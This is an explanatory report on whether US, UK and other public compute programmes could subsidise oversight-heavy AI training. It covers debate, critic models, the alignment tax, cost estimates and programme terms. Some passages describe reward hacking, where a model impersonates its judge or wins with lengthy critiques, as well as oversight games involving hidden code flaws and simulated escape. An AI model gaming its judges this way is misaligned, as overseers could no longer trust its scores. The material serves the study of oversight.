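# Public Compute Programmes as Subsidies for Oversight-Heavy AI Training

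## What does it mean to subsidise AI oversight with public computing time?

Public compute is computing capacity for AI that a government owns, funds or buys and then allocates to users. Governments have paid for supercomputers since the twentieth century, mostly for science, weather forecasting and defence. More recently they have added machines and purchasing schemes for AI. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, sorts public compute schemes into four types: general-purpose supercomputers, supercomputers built for AI, networks of smaller regional facilities, and vouchers or subsidies that users spend with commercial providers.

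In oversight-heavy training, much of the cost goes to having people, other models or both check and judge the model's outputs or reasoning. A government that wanted more of this training could, in principle, subsidise it by providing computing time. None of the main public programmes is meant to do this for frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability.

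The stated purpose of public compute programmes is to widen access to computing for research and business, rather than to support AI oversight. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot led by the National Science Foundation (NSF) since 2024, gives researchers, students, startups and small businesses access to computers and data from federal agencies and private companies, according to NSF's progress report *NAIRR at 2 years*. Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a group of supercomputers for researchers and smaller firms. The government's guidance page, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, says it aims to relieve an acute shortage of public computing for research and development. *AI Factories*, a page from EuroHPC JU, the joint body through which the EU and participating states buy supercomputing, describes the EU's AI Factories as centres around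 AI supercomputers that offer free computing and support to startups and smaller companies and also serve scientists. The larger AI Gigafactories are still out to tender. Consortia would build and run them, and EuroHPC JU and several states would buy computing time from them. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) reports that China is linking its data centres and supercomputers into a national network that researchers pay to use, and that India is building a cloud marketplace for researchers, students and entrepreneurs. The closest any of these programmes comes to subsidising commercial model training is a British scheme that gives selected startups access to AIRR, which Sovereign AI, a government initiative, presents as a way to help them build and compete.

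### How developers train a large model

A large AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for governments, divides training into two main stages.

Developers first pretrain the network by feeding it billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other data, while an algorithm corrects the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and lasts weeks or months. It produces a base model, which contains a broad range of information but still needs to be adapted for use.

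Developers shape a model's behaviour during post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the base model further on a chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, which are scored, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct or a program passes its tests. No such check exists for an essay or a piece of advice, so developers rely on human preferences, often through a second model trained to predict them. The *International AI Safety Report* describes post-training as needing a moderate amount of computing and a great deal of labour, although artificially generated data is now reducing the labour.

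Oversight happens mainly at the scoring step. Developers can also filter the data beforehand and monitor the finished model afterwards, but the score determines what the model learns. Reinforcement learning requires a great many scores, so judging each answer more carefully quickly becomes expensive.

Most public programmes allocate computing time in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour, so a hundred chips running for ten hours use a thousand GPU-hours. Isambard-AI, the AIRR machine at Bristol, has 5,448 chips and can supply about 131,000 GPU-hours a day. One startup can get at most 1 million GPU-hours through Sovereign AI, equal to the whole of Isambard-AI for a little under eight days. A pretraining run near the bottom of the range above, with ten thousand chips running for four weeks, would use 6.7 million.

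GPU-hours are an imperfect unit because chips differ in speed. An hour on one of Isambard-AI's Nvidia chips and an hour on one of the Intel chips in Dawn, the AIRR machine at Cambridge, both count as one GPU-hour. To compare machines, analysts therefore use H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a widely used data-centre chip) that would supply the same capacity. Nagar and Eaves put NAIRR's capacity in August 2025 at 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 billion billion operations per second, and equated that with roughly 5,000 H100s. Their conversion implies about 750 trillion operations per second per chip, and assuming a different arithmetic precision would change the number of H100s. Running continuously for a year, 5,000 H100s would supply about 44 million GPU-hours.

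### Scalable oversight

The simplest form of oversight is to have people read and rate a model's answers. But people are slower and more expensive than machines, and on some tasks they cannot tell whether an answer is right. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks too hard or too numerous for them to judge unaided.

AI output can be too hard for people to review, or there can be too much of it, and researchers have given these separate problems different weight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) focused on making good use of limited human attention, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) focused on systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of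 AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before the output exceeds what experts can understand.

Four methods recur in the literature.

- Human feedback: people compare or rate answers, and training moves the model towards the ones they prefer.
- Step-by-step checking, or process supervision: a person or a model grades each step of the reasoning as well as, or instead of, the final answer, which in mathematics can work better than grading the answer alone, as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes.
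- AI critics: a model points out flaws in another model's work, which has helped people find errors in summaries and code, although critics also invent errors, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).
- Debate: two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, human or machine, who may be weaker than either and who decides which answer the arguments support.

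Debate rests on the hope that judging an argument is easier than solving the problem. In theory the gain is very large. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) restates the original result that, with enough rounds, an idealised judge could certify the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. But training may never find a winning strategy for the honest side even if one exists, so the paper argues that learning should be central to the study of debate. Experimental support is more modest. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises findings that judges do better with two debaters than with a single AI adviser that has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

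These methods use different resources. Human feedback takes people's time. Debate takes computing time because models have to write several arguments for every label, and a critic model that reads every answer takes computing time too. Step-by-step checking can take a great deal of both. A programme that offers only computing time can subsidise the machine work but not the human work.

It is also unclear which method a government should buy. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls it premature to rank debate, step-by-step checking and a related method for AI agents in commercial use. Step-by-step checking has worked well where someone can verify the answer to each step, but open-ended work often lacks verifiable answers. Human feedback is standard practice, but Bodkin and colleagues, writing in October 2026, found no documented case of a frontier developer using the more elaborate protocols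 in production. People outside the companies cannot yet look up what those protocols cost at full scale or how much safety they add.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building an aligned system, one that reliably does what its developers and users intend, instead of an equally capable unaligned one. Some papers call it the "safety tax". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) uses that term for some researchers' theory that safe AI may be much more expensive to produce than accident-prone AI.

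The tax may be small, and for some kinds of oversight it may be negative. Human feedback makes a model more useful as well as better behaved, so developers already fund it for commercial reasons. A subsidy matters only for oversight they would not otherwise fund.

A developer's interest in checking its AI models can differ from the public's. Suppose, with invented figures, that an extra round of checking costs $10 million and prevents $30 million of expected harm, of which $5 million would have fallen on the developer through lost customers and legal claims. Society as a whole would gain a net $20 million, but the developer would lose $5 million, so it has a reason to skip the checking. Economists call the harm that falls on outsiders a negative externality. Competition strengthens the developer's reason to skip, since a company that spends an extra month on checking gives its rivals a month's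 lead and has no assurance that they will check their own models.

A published oversight method is a public good, because every developer can use it and one developer's use takes nothing from another's. Nagar and Eaves explain that those who create public goods capture few of the financial returns and usually need outside support. A company will pay for oversight research that helps its own products, but it has less reason to pay for findings that help everyone.

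Sastry and colleagues treat subsidised computing as one way to correct both kinds of failure. A regulator could instead require the checking, or liability law could make the developer pay for more of the harm. Either would leave the cost with the developer rather than the taxpayer.

### Machine time instead of money

A subsidy in kind is support that the state gives as goods or services instead of cash. The official *Glossary* of the British subsidy rules defines financial assistance as support from public resources "whether monetary or in kind". Under the *Subsidy Control Act 2022*, such assistance is a subsidy if it gives an economic advantage to particular enterprises over others and could affect competition, investment or trade. A grant of supercomputer time to one AI company can easily meet that test.

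The British programme's *AI open access call*, which closed to applications in July 2026, offered up to 1.4 million GPU-hours per project on Isambard-AI but no money, and it required business applicants to fund part of their project's costs. A team using such a grant to study debate would have the computing time to run its debaters and train its model, but it would need other funding to pay its human judges.

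Many economists prefer cash to support in kind, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, usually because recipients know best what they lack. The objection has some force for oversight, where part of the expense is paying people. An advantage of machine time is that the operator can measure how much each user takes and can cut a user off. But measuring use doesn't establish whether the subsidy has increased oversight. A company with its own chips could move its existing checks onto the public machine and use the freed chips to make its model more capable. It would then be doing no more oversight than before, even though the public machine's records would show only oversight work.

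### Two proposals

Subsidising oversight with public compute can mean two quite different policies:

- **(a)** paying the extra oversight cost of frontier training;
- **(b)** paying for research and smaller models that make oversight cheaper or better.

Under proposal (a), a frontier developer would train its next model with more checking than it would otherwise buy, and the government would supply the added computing. The argument for public funding is the externality, since the public avoids the harm. The recipient would be a large company and the direct benefit would be limited to one model, so the government would have to pay again for the next. The grant would have to be large enough to affect the company's decision, and it would have to fund checking that the company would not otherwise do.

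Under proposal (b), a university group or a small company might use its allocation of machine time to test whether debate gives better training scores than a single critic on a model well below the frontier, and then publish the result. The argument for this subsidy is the public good. The sums are smaller and any developer can use the findings, but no developer has to, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives evidence of this risk. It reports that when Engels and colleagues tested oversight protocols in four games in 2025, debate did best at a given gap in strength between overseer and overseen, but every protocol succeeded less often as the overseen model grew stronger.

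Existing programmes are much closer to (b). Davies and Vipra list AI safety research among the uses that AI-specific public machines serve well. NAIRR already supports related work, including the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, which, according to NSF, will let researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. Sastry and colleagues make a general case for such spending as "differential technological development", in which governments use computing time to bring forward technologies that reduce risk, so that they arrive before the technologies that create it. They also suggest that subsidies may encourage companies to develop AI safely, which is the idea behind (a).

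If research under (b) halved the cost of a useful check, a government would have less of the alignment tax to cover under (a), and some developers might start paying for the check themselves.

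## What does heavy oversight cost, and how much of the bill is computing?

A grant of GPU-hours covers computing but not labour, so its value depends on how the cost of oversight divides between them. The labour includes experts who grade answers, annotators who mark each step of a solution, and auditors who re-check a sample of what AI overseers have approved. The computing runs AI critics, debaters and judges, as well as reward models, which are networks trained to predict the score a person or a stronger judge would give. Developers often put the same question to an AI judge several times and average the verdicts because a single verdict is noisy, and each repeat adds to the computing bill.

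### The cost of one training episode

An episode, which many papers call a rollout, is one attempt by the model at one task during reinforcement learning. A simple formula gives its average cost:

cost per episode = c_p + f·n·c_o + g·w

- c_p is the cost of running the model for one attempt and updating its weights.
- f is the share of episodes that AI overseers check, n is the number of overseer calls on each of those episodes, and c_o is the cost of one call.
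- g is the share of episodes that people check, and w is the cost of one human check.

The middle term is the computing part of oversight and the last term is the labour.

In an example with invented prices, running and updating the model costs $0.20 per episode. AI overseers check every episode with three calls at $0.10 each, which adds $0.30. People check one episode in a hundred at $50 per check, which adds an average of $0.50. The total is $1.00 per episode, of which $0.80 is oversight, and computing makes up 37.5% of that $0.80. If the developer cuts only the human checks, computing's share of the oversight cost rises quickly.

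| Share of episodes that people check | AI oversight | Human checks | Total oversight | Computing share of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.30 | $0.50 | $0.80 | 37.5% |
| 0.6% | $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.60 | 50% |
| 0.1% | $0.30 | $0.05 | $0.35 | about 86% |

A grant that covered all the AI oversight would be worth $0.30 an episode in every row. The developer would still have to pay $0.50 an episode for people in the first row, but only $0.05 in the last. So a compute grant covers a larger share of the bill as AI overseers replace people. Whether the oversight in the last row is as good as in the first depends on how well the AI overseers do the work they take over from people.

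The formula leaves out fixed costs, such as building a set of human labels or training a judge, which a developer pays once and spreads over many episodes. It also leaves out the number of episodes. A method that needs twice as many episodes to reach the same quality doubles every term, including the ordinary training cost c_p.

### What people cost

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known exercise in human step-checking. OpenAI had labellers mark each step of model-written solutions to hard mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. The training set contained 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or about 11 labels a solution. At invented prices, the labels would cost $800,000 at $1 each, or $8 million if the work needed specialists at $10 each.

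Because human labels were expensive, the team could not easily collect fresh ones for each controlled comparison, so it used its largest reward model to label data for smaller ones. Using these labels, it estimated that the data was about 2.6 times as efficient when most of the labelled answers were wrong but convincing, rather than selected at random. If human labels behave the same way, a developer could train an equally good reward model with well under half as many human checks.

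Later work tries to remove the human labeller. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes expert labelling of every step as prohibitively expensive at scale and aims to produce the labels with AI verification, without people or known correct answers. In the formula, this moves spending from g·w to f·n·c_o, which a compute grant can fund.

Estimates for the whole industry are much rougher. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang added up estimated 2024 revenues for data-labelling companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. They compared the total with the publicly reported computing cost of the final training runs behind six leading models of that year, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B. By their estimate, labelling cost about 3.1 times as much. They also estimated that labelling costs had grown 88-fold in a year, but they attribute most of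 the increase to one fast-growing company and do not expect it to continue.

The ratio of 3.1 depends heavily on what each side includes. The labelling companies' revenue can include work for customers other than the six developers, and much of what they sell is example answers and new tasks rather than checks on a model's output. The computing side counts only the final training runs, but developers spend far more on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final runs at 9.6% of research and development computing for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. If shares like these held for Zhu and Kang's six developers, human data would cost roughly 30% to 70% as much as all their research and development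 computing. That would still be a large sum, but it would not support the claim that labour costs more than computing.

Zhu and Kang also compared data and computing costs for two models whose developers had published their training costs. MiniMax-M1's reinforcement learning used about $500,000 of computing and about 140,000 training samples. Zhu and Kang assumed that a person would charge $100 to produce each sample, which gives $14 million, or 28 times the computing cost. SkyRL-SQL, a model for database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 annotations, which at the same rate gives $60,000 and a ratio of 167. At $10 a sample, the ratios would be about 3 and 17. The $100 is a guess, and the MiniMax figure estimates what human labelling would have cost, regardless of how the data was actually produced.

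These two cases also show why the timing of human work matters. When a person writes a problem together with its correct answer, a program can mark every later attempt for almost nothing, so the labour is a fixed cost. Essays and advice have no answer key, so people must judge every new attempt, and the labour cost recurs for as long as training lasts.

*A Stargate for Data*, by the commentator willdepue, puts more recent spending at roughly $7 billion a year across outside vendors, but gives no method. None of these estimates comes from a developer reporting its own spending on oversight. The research group Epoch AI has broken down spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, using press reports for Anthropic and stock-market filings for the other two. Its categories are research computing, other computing, staff and a remainder, so human data and oversight could fall under several of them.

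### How few human checks could debate need?

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) examines how far computing could replace labour in principle. It starts with the example of a model that drafts legal contracts. One wrong comma can cost millions, but paying experts to read a whole contract for every training example would be far too expensive.

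In one of their protocols, the first debater writes out every step of its work, the second points to one step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a task of T steps, the honest debater needs computing time of the order of T log T, only modestly more than doing the task itself, while the number of human judgements stays constant however large T is. Earlier debate theory let the debaters use unlimited computing, which no real model has. "Doubly efficient" means that both the debaters and the judge work within realistic limits.

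A constant number of human judgements can still be very large. Because people disagree, the paper has a second protocol for judgements that vary at random. It assumes that a small shift in people's answers can change the probability of the final result by at most K times as much, and the number of human judgements then grows with K². As printed, the protocol has the judge draw 192 × d² × log 100 samples to settle a disputed step, where d is 150K rounded up. With K equal to 1 and a natural logarithm, that is about 20 million samples. These constants were chosen to make a proof work, and a computer-checked version uses different ones, so 20 million is not a forecast. The theorem also gives no practical estimate of g·w.

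It also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgement very accurately, and that people could verify the whole argument if they had time to read it. It leaves open what happens when human judgement is wrong on some questions rather than merely variable.

A follow-up paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), calls human time one of the most expensive resources and counts the bits a judge must read to decide a debate. If a circuit of s logic gates can perform the computation, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. For a circuit of about a million gates, that is 23 bits. Twenty identify the gate that the second debater disputes, and the other three give that gate's claimed output and its two inputs. The count excludes the work of the first debater, who has to write out the value of all million gates.

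In theory, then, these protocols replace a great deal of labour with computing, which makes a compute grant more useful. Another theoretical paper, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), studies similar protocols with a single AI prover, which would remove the need to run an opponent. All of these results concern what an ideal protocol could achieve. Measured costs come from training runs, most of them small.

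### What AI overseers add to a training run

At the low end of the range, oversight takes almost no computing time. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a first stage of reinforcement learning in which computing the rewards took about 11 seconds (0.003 hours) over 150 training steps. The whole stage lasted about 2.7 hours for the smaller of the paper's two models. Generating answers took 37% of that time and updating the weights took 22%. Much of the rest went to supporting calculations and transferring the updated weights.

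Using an AI judge can add substantially to the computing needed for training. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) trained a model to search for information, with a larger model judging how useful each round of searching was. Ordinary training took 8.8 hours on four GPUs. Training with the judge, which needed its own GPU, took 11.7 hours on five. The paper reports the increase as about 33%, which is the increase in elapsed time. GPU-hours rose by 66%, from 35.2 to 58.5.

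The gap between clock time and computing appears again in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), which trains reward models with the help of critiques written by people. For a model with 7 billion weights, a training step took 156 seconds without the method, 289 when the system scored critiques and generated answers in turn, and 196 when it did both at once. For a model with 32 billion weights, the times were 655, 874 and 766 seconds. Overlapping the two jobs saves waiting and can use chips that would otherwise sit idle, but it doesn't remove the computing needed to score the critiques.

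A large judge model can take up half of the computing in a training run. In *DecomposeRL* (2026), a project on checking factual claims, the standard run used two H100 chips for 120 hours. One chip trained the model and the other hosted a judge with 32 billion weights, so the judge's chip accounted for half of the 240 GPU-hours.

At the top of the range, scoring uses almost the entire training budget. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) trains a small model to suggest ideas that help a larger one solve problems. To score each idea, the larger model attempts the problem 128 times with it, and a judge marks every attempt. With eight ideas per problem, this takes 1,024 attempts and 1,024 judge calls before the small model's weights change. The method isn't specific to safety, but it shows how a very large n in the formula affects a training budget.

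Some oversight computing does not appear in the reported GPU-hours. *RubricEM* (2026) trained a research assistant on 10,368 H100 GPU-hours over 20 days, less than 1% of the largest grant under the British open access call. Each batch of work also required 32 calls to an outside AI model to write marking schemes and 256 to score the results. These calls went through a paid online service that could not keep up, and after the first week the team cut its own machine from 32 chips to 16. More free chips would not have helped, since the shortage was in judging. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) likewise reports about 11,300 H100 GPU-hours for training alone, while its judges ran partly on outside services. A public programme could avoid this problem by hosting open-weight judges on its own machines, but a recipient who preferred a commercial model as judge would need cash.

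Debate raises costs in other ways. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind in which one model learns both to solve mathematics problems and, as a critic, to argue that a solution is wrong. A weaker model judges each exchange eight times, and the average verdict becomes the reward. The ordinary method it was compared with also used eight verdicts per solution, so the judge accounts for little of the difference in cost. The extra cost comes partly from writing the critiques but mostly from slower learning. Debate needed more training steps to reach its best accuracy because only about half of each batch teaches the model to solve problems, and because the team had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable. Giving the critic its own weights would stop the roles interfering with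 each other, but it would double the memory required.

AI oversight took up between a thousandth of a training run and nearly all of it, depending on the task and the judge, so there is no single overhead figure to give a government. Most of these runs were small by commercial standards, and costs at the frontier may differ.

### Does more computing buy better oversight?

A judge that needs much less computing often does nearly as well. *DecomposeRL* also tried replacing its judge with eight small models of 400 million weights each. This cut the run from 240 GPU-hours to 48, plus a one-off 24 to train the small judges, which can be shared across runs. Average accuracy fell from 86.3 to 85.8 on the kind of data the system had trained on, and by about a point on each of two other tests. Larger judges can take more computing to train. *REAL* (2026) lists about 100 GPU-hours for a judge with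 7 billion weights and 500 for one with 32 billion, on an older type of chip.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a large judge, which has 8 billion weights and writes out its verdicts, with a much smaller one that uses a probe, a simple classifier that computes a score from a model's internal state. Judging took 25 hours with the large judge and 2.3 hours with the small one, but the model trained with the small judge scored higher on a test of science questions, 0.643 against 0.594. A commercial model labelled the 500 responses needed to prepare the probe, at a cost of about $2.43.

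Results like these weaken the case for a large compute subsidy, since a check that costs almost nothing needs no public money. But they rest on average scores, which hide rare failures. A cheap judge that is right nearly as often as an expensive one may still miss the rare and serious failures that would make a government want oversight.

Using more computing in a debate also doesn't always improve the result. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of models on coding and logic problems, with the weaker model in each pair judging the stronger one's answers. In three pairs, adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 percentage points, on a measure that gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the extra computing used to run the critic made no difference. The critics in those pairs were no better than the judges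 at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges tended to summarise the critics' objections instead of checking them.

Where the critic did help, one critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added cost without changing the verdicts. On the coding problems, spending the extra computing on a second adviser in favour of the answer did not close the gap with debate, because the judge needed an independent objection.

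Kenton and colleagues found that another round of debate helped when they weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting its answers to under fifty words. With that judge, letting the generator reply to the critic made the verdicts more reliable during training and raised the model's accuracy. Early experiments with the normal judge found no advantage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* differs in an important way, because it looked only at single verdicts and did not train a model on them. Together, the two studies suggest that the right amount of debate depends on how good the judge is. A subsidy that simply paid for more rounds would not take this into account.

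More spending may also help only up to a point when the overseer is far weaker than the model. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied four games in which a guard model tries to catch or stop an opponent. It rated the models on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. It then calculated the chance of successful oversight across a 400-point gap in general ability, allowing for a chain in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. With the best chain, the calculated success rate was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in finding hidden flaws in code and 9.4% in a simulated escape attempt.

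The debate figure looks much better than the rest, but a judge guessing at random would score 50%. The researchers measured success but did not estimate its cost. Their model suggests that longer chains help in some games as the gap grows, but each link would need its own overseer and testing, and one failure breaks the chain. The games are simple and the researchers told the models to misbehave, so the percentages are poor guides to real training, but they give reason to doubt that oversight improves smoothly with the number of GPU-hours spent on it.

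### When oversight also makes the model better

Like human feedback, some other kinds of oversight make a model more capable, and wherever that happens the alignment tax is smaller than the cost of the oversight.

Step-checking is an early example. A company selling a mathematics assistant would want the accuracy it adds, whether or not the company cared about safety. Lightman and colleagues compared their step-by-step reward model with one trained only on whether final answers were right. They used each to pick the best of many solutions written by a separate model. On recent science and mathematics exams, the step-by-step model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time and the other model 63.8%. On held-out problems like those it had trained on, the step-by-step model reached 78.2% with up to 1,860 solutions to choose from.

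Debate training gave a smaller gain of the same kind. The ordinary method in Kenton and colleagues' experiment suffered from reward hacking: the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of solving the problems. It began inserting remarks that impersonated the judge, and 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every answer. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the ordinary method, and then held steady. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The steadiness may be worth more to a developer than the two points, because without an answer key nobody can see when accuracy has peaked. If accuracy doesn't collapse, the developer doesn't have to guess when to stop.

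Better feedback can reduce the total computing used in training. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a small model to imitate a larger one and adds critiques and rewrites of the small model's wrong answers. Late in training, each step took about 870 seconds, compared with 560 for the ordinary method. But training reached its best version of the model after 40 steps instead of 80, and the total was 17.2 GPU-hours, 42% of what the ordinary method used. With a different pair of models, the critiques raised the average test score from 54.7 to 57.2.

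*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) uses an existing reward model, with no new judge, to assign credit or blame to individual words in an answer. This added 5.7% to 9.1% to GPU time, and for one model it raised scores on two tests of general helpfulness by 12.2 and 10.8 percentage points. It would be hard to say whether the extra computing counts as oversight or product development.

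This is awkward for a subsidy. In the invented example, oversight costs $0.80 an episode. If the improvement it makes to the model is worth $0.60 an episode to the developer, the net tax is only $0.20. A grant of $0.30 in computing would more than cover that, and the government would be paying partly for a more profitable product. If the improvement were worth $0.90 instead, the developer would have a reason to buy all the oversight itself. Auditing oversight spending is difficult partly because a record of judge calls would look the same in both cases.

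These gains come largely from tasks where improvement is easy to measure, so the overlap shouldn't be overstated. For Kenton and colleagues, the most critical open question is whether debate's benefits carry over to work without verifiable answers. Some of the extra structure they tested made results worse. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster reward hacking than showing it one, and making the model set out its solution in numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. Without a word limit, the critic learned to win by writing at length because the judge favoured long answers.

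Some oversight may never improve a product. A check for rare sabotage, or for dishonesty that customers would not notice, could cost a great deal without changing any benchmark score. The argument for a subsidy is strongest for such checks, but most published overheads come from research that used a judge to improve a model.

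## What do the US and UK programmes offer, and on what terms?

The American and British programmes both give researchers and smaller companies free computing time. America's NAIRR pools machines and services owned by federal agencies and private companies, while Britain's AIRR consists mainly of supercomputers that the government paid for.

### The National AI Research Resource

The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the NAIRR pilot in January 2024. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), a call for bids to run the long-term service, reports 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners in the pilot. They contribute computing, data, AI models, licensed software and expertise in kind. The private partners include Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building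 out the government's AI research infrastructure*.

The pilot reached over 400 research teams and educators in its first 18 months. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the figure was about 900, across all 50 states, after two and a half years. NSF puts the number of research projects alone at over 800.

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026. NSF is now turning it into a permanent service, and in September 2026 announced an operations centre to run it. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, on a five-year, $35 million award. Its staff will build a single web portal, provide training and support, coordinate the organisations that supply computing, and gradually take over the pilot's functions.

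The $35 million pays for the service, not the computing. Under NSF's call for bids, the centre cannot use the award to buy or operate the machines that researchers compute on, to run competitions to select and fund new machines, or to do its own research projects. The award comes to $7 million a year, which would rent 3.5 million GPU-hours at an assumed price of $2 each. That is about 8% of what NAIRR's August 2025 capacity, roughly 5,000 H100s, could supply in a year.

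NAIRR can therefore offer only as much computing as agencies and companies are willing to contribute. The companies also influence how it is used, since their technical staff help allocate what they give. This makes NAIRR an odd way to carry out proposal (a), in which the government would pay the extra oversight costs of frontier training. OpenAI, one of the companies the subsidy would target, is already a NAIRR donor.

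Researchers and educators based in the United States, including those at startups and small businesses, can apply to NAIRR with a project proposal. NAIRR offers a mix of supercomputer time, cloud credits, models and datasets, so it has no single maximum grant to compare with the British limits.

When NSF opened the NAIRR pilot, it named "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" as one of the first priority topics, alongside health, the environment and infrastructure. One of the long-term programme's four goals is to advance "AI interpretability, security, and trust", and the other three concern discovery, the workforce, and access to computing. A university group studying how to catch errors in a model's reasoning would fit the trust goal well. But the goal describes research that NAIRR is meant to support, and it places no duty on a startup that uses NAIRR to train a product.

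The operations centre will set security requirements for users, and NSF wants it to emphasise openness, reciprocity and transparency in research. Its main responsibilities are to organise the service, build up its resources and user community, and manage the handover from the pilot. They do not include checking how users supervise the models they train.

### Will the American money last?

The federal task force that designed NAIRR estimated in January 2023 that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Congress has never provided close to that amount. The CREATE AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in 2023 and again in 2025, would establish NAIRR in law. In June 2026, House members from both parties proposed a broader package. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as codifying existing federal AI programmes while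 overriding state AI laws for three years. Writing NAIRR into law would make it harder for a later administration to drop, but Congress would still have to fund it each year.

NSF will review the operations centre's performance after 24 months. Continued support, including a possible five-year renewal, depends on NAIRR's priorities, the centre's results and the availability of funds.

In July 2026 the US government pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). On the same occasion, the White House's senior science adviser told lawmakers that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. A university could therefore have free computing but too little money for staff and human judges.

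Work related to AI safety has no special protection from funding cuts. NSF began cancelling grants in large numbers in April 2025, after the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, judged them too focused on diversity. According to Government Executive, the cancelled grants included work on detecting deepfakes.

### The Department of Energy and California

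The largest public AI machines in the United States will belong to the Department of Energy's national laboratories. In October 2025 the department announced two Nvidia systems for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois: Equinox, with 10,000 chips, and Solstice, with 100,000. NAIRR has the equivalent of 5,000 H100s. Solstice would have twenty times as many chips, each faster than an H100. The department also announced a $1 billion partnership with the chipmaker AMD for two machines at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The companies involved will supply equipment and capital and share the computing power with the government.

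These machines are meant mainly for science, energy and national security. Much of the work is part of the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The San Diego centre's deputy director told Bruch that the NAIRR operations centre is also aligned with the mission.

Under a long-standing Department of Energy rule, outside users of its research facilities pay nothing if they intend to publish their results and the full cost if they want to keep them private. That rule suits the published research of proposal (b) better than proposal (a), because a frontier developer is unlikely to publish the details of how it trained its latest model.

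California's CalCompute is at a much earlier stage. SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, provides for a consortium to design a public computing cluster, preferably within the University of California, and to report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. That part of the law takes effect only once the legislature funds it. The cluster is meant to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The consortium must also recommend how to choose users and projects, so California could build an oversight condition into the programme before it has any users.

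### Britain's machines

*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that AIRR started with £250 million invested in two supercomputers. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Dawn in Cambridge has 1,024 Intel chips. According to the OECD, the government has committed over £350 million to the two by 2030.

A third machine, Zenith, is now in service. The University of Cambridge officially launched it in June 2026, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public funding body that handles most AIRR applications, is already awarding time on it, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. It is less clear whether Dawn is still part of AIRR. The UK government's official programme page, *AI Research Resource*, lists only Isambard-AI and Zenith, but the University of Cambridge's *Dawn* still describes Dawn as part of AIRR.

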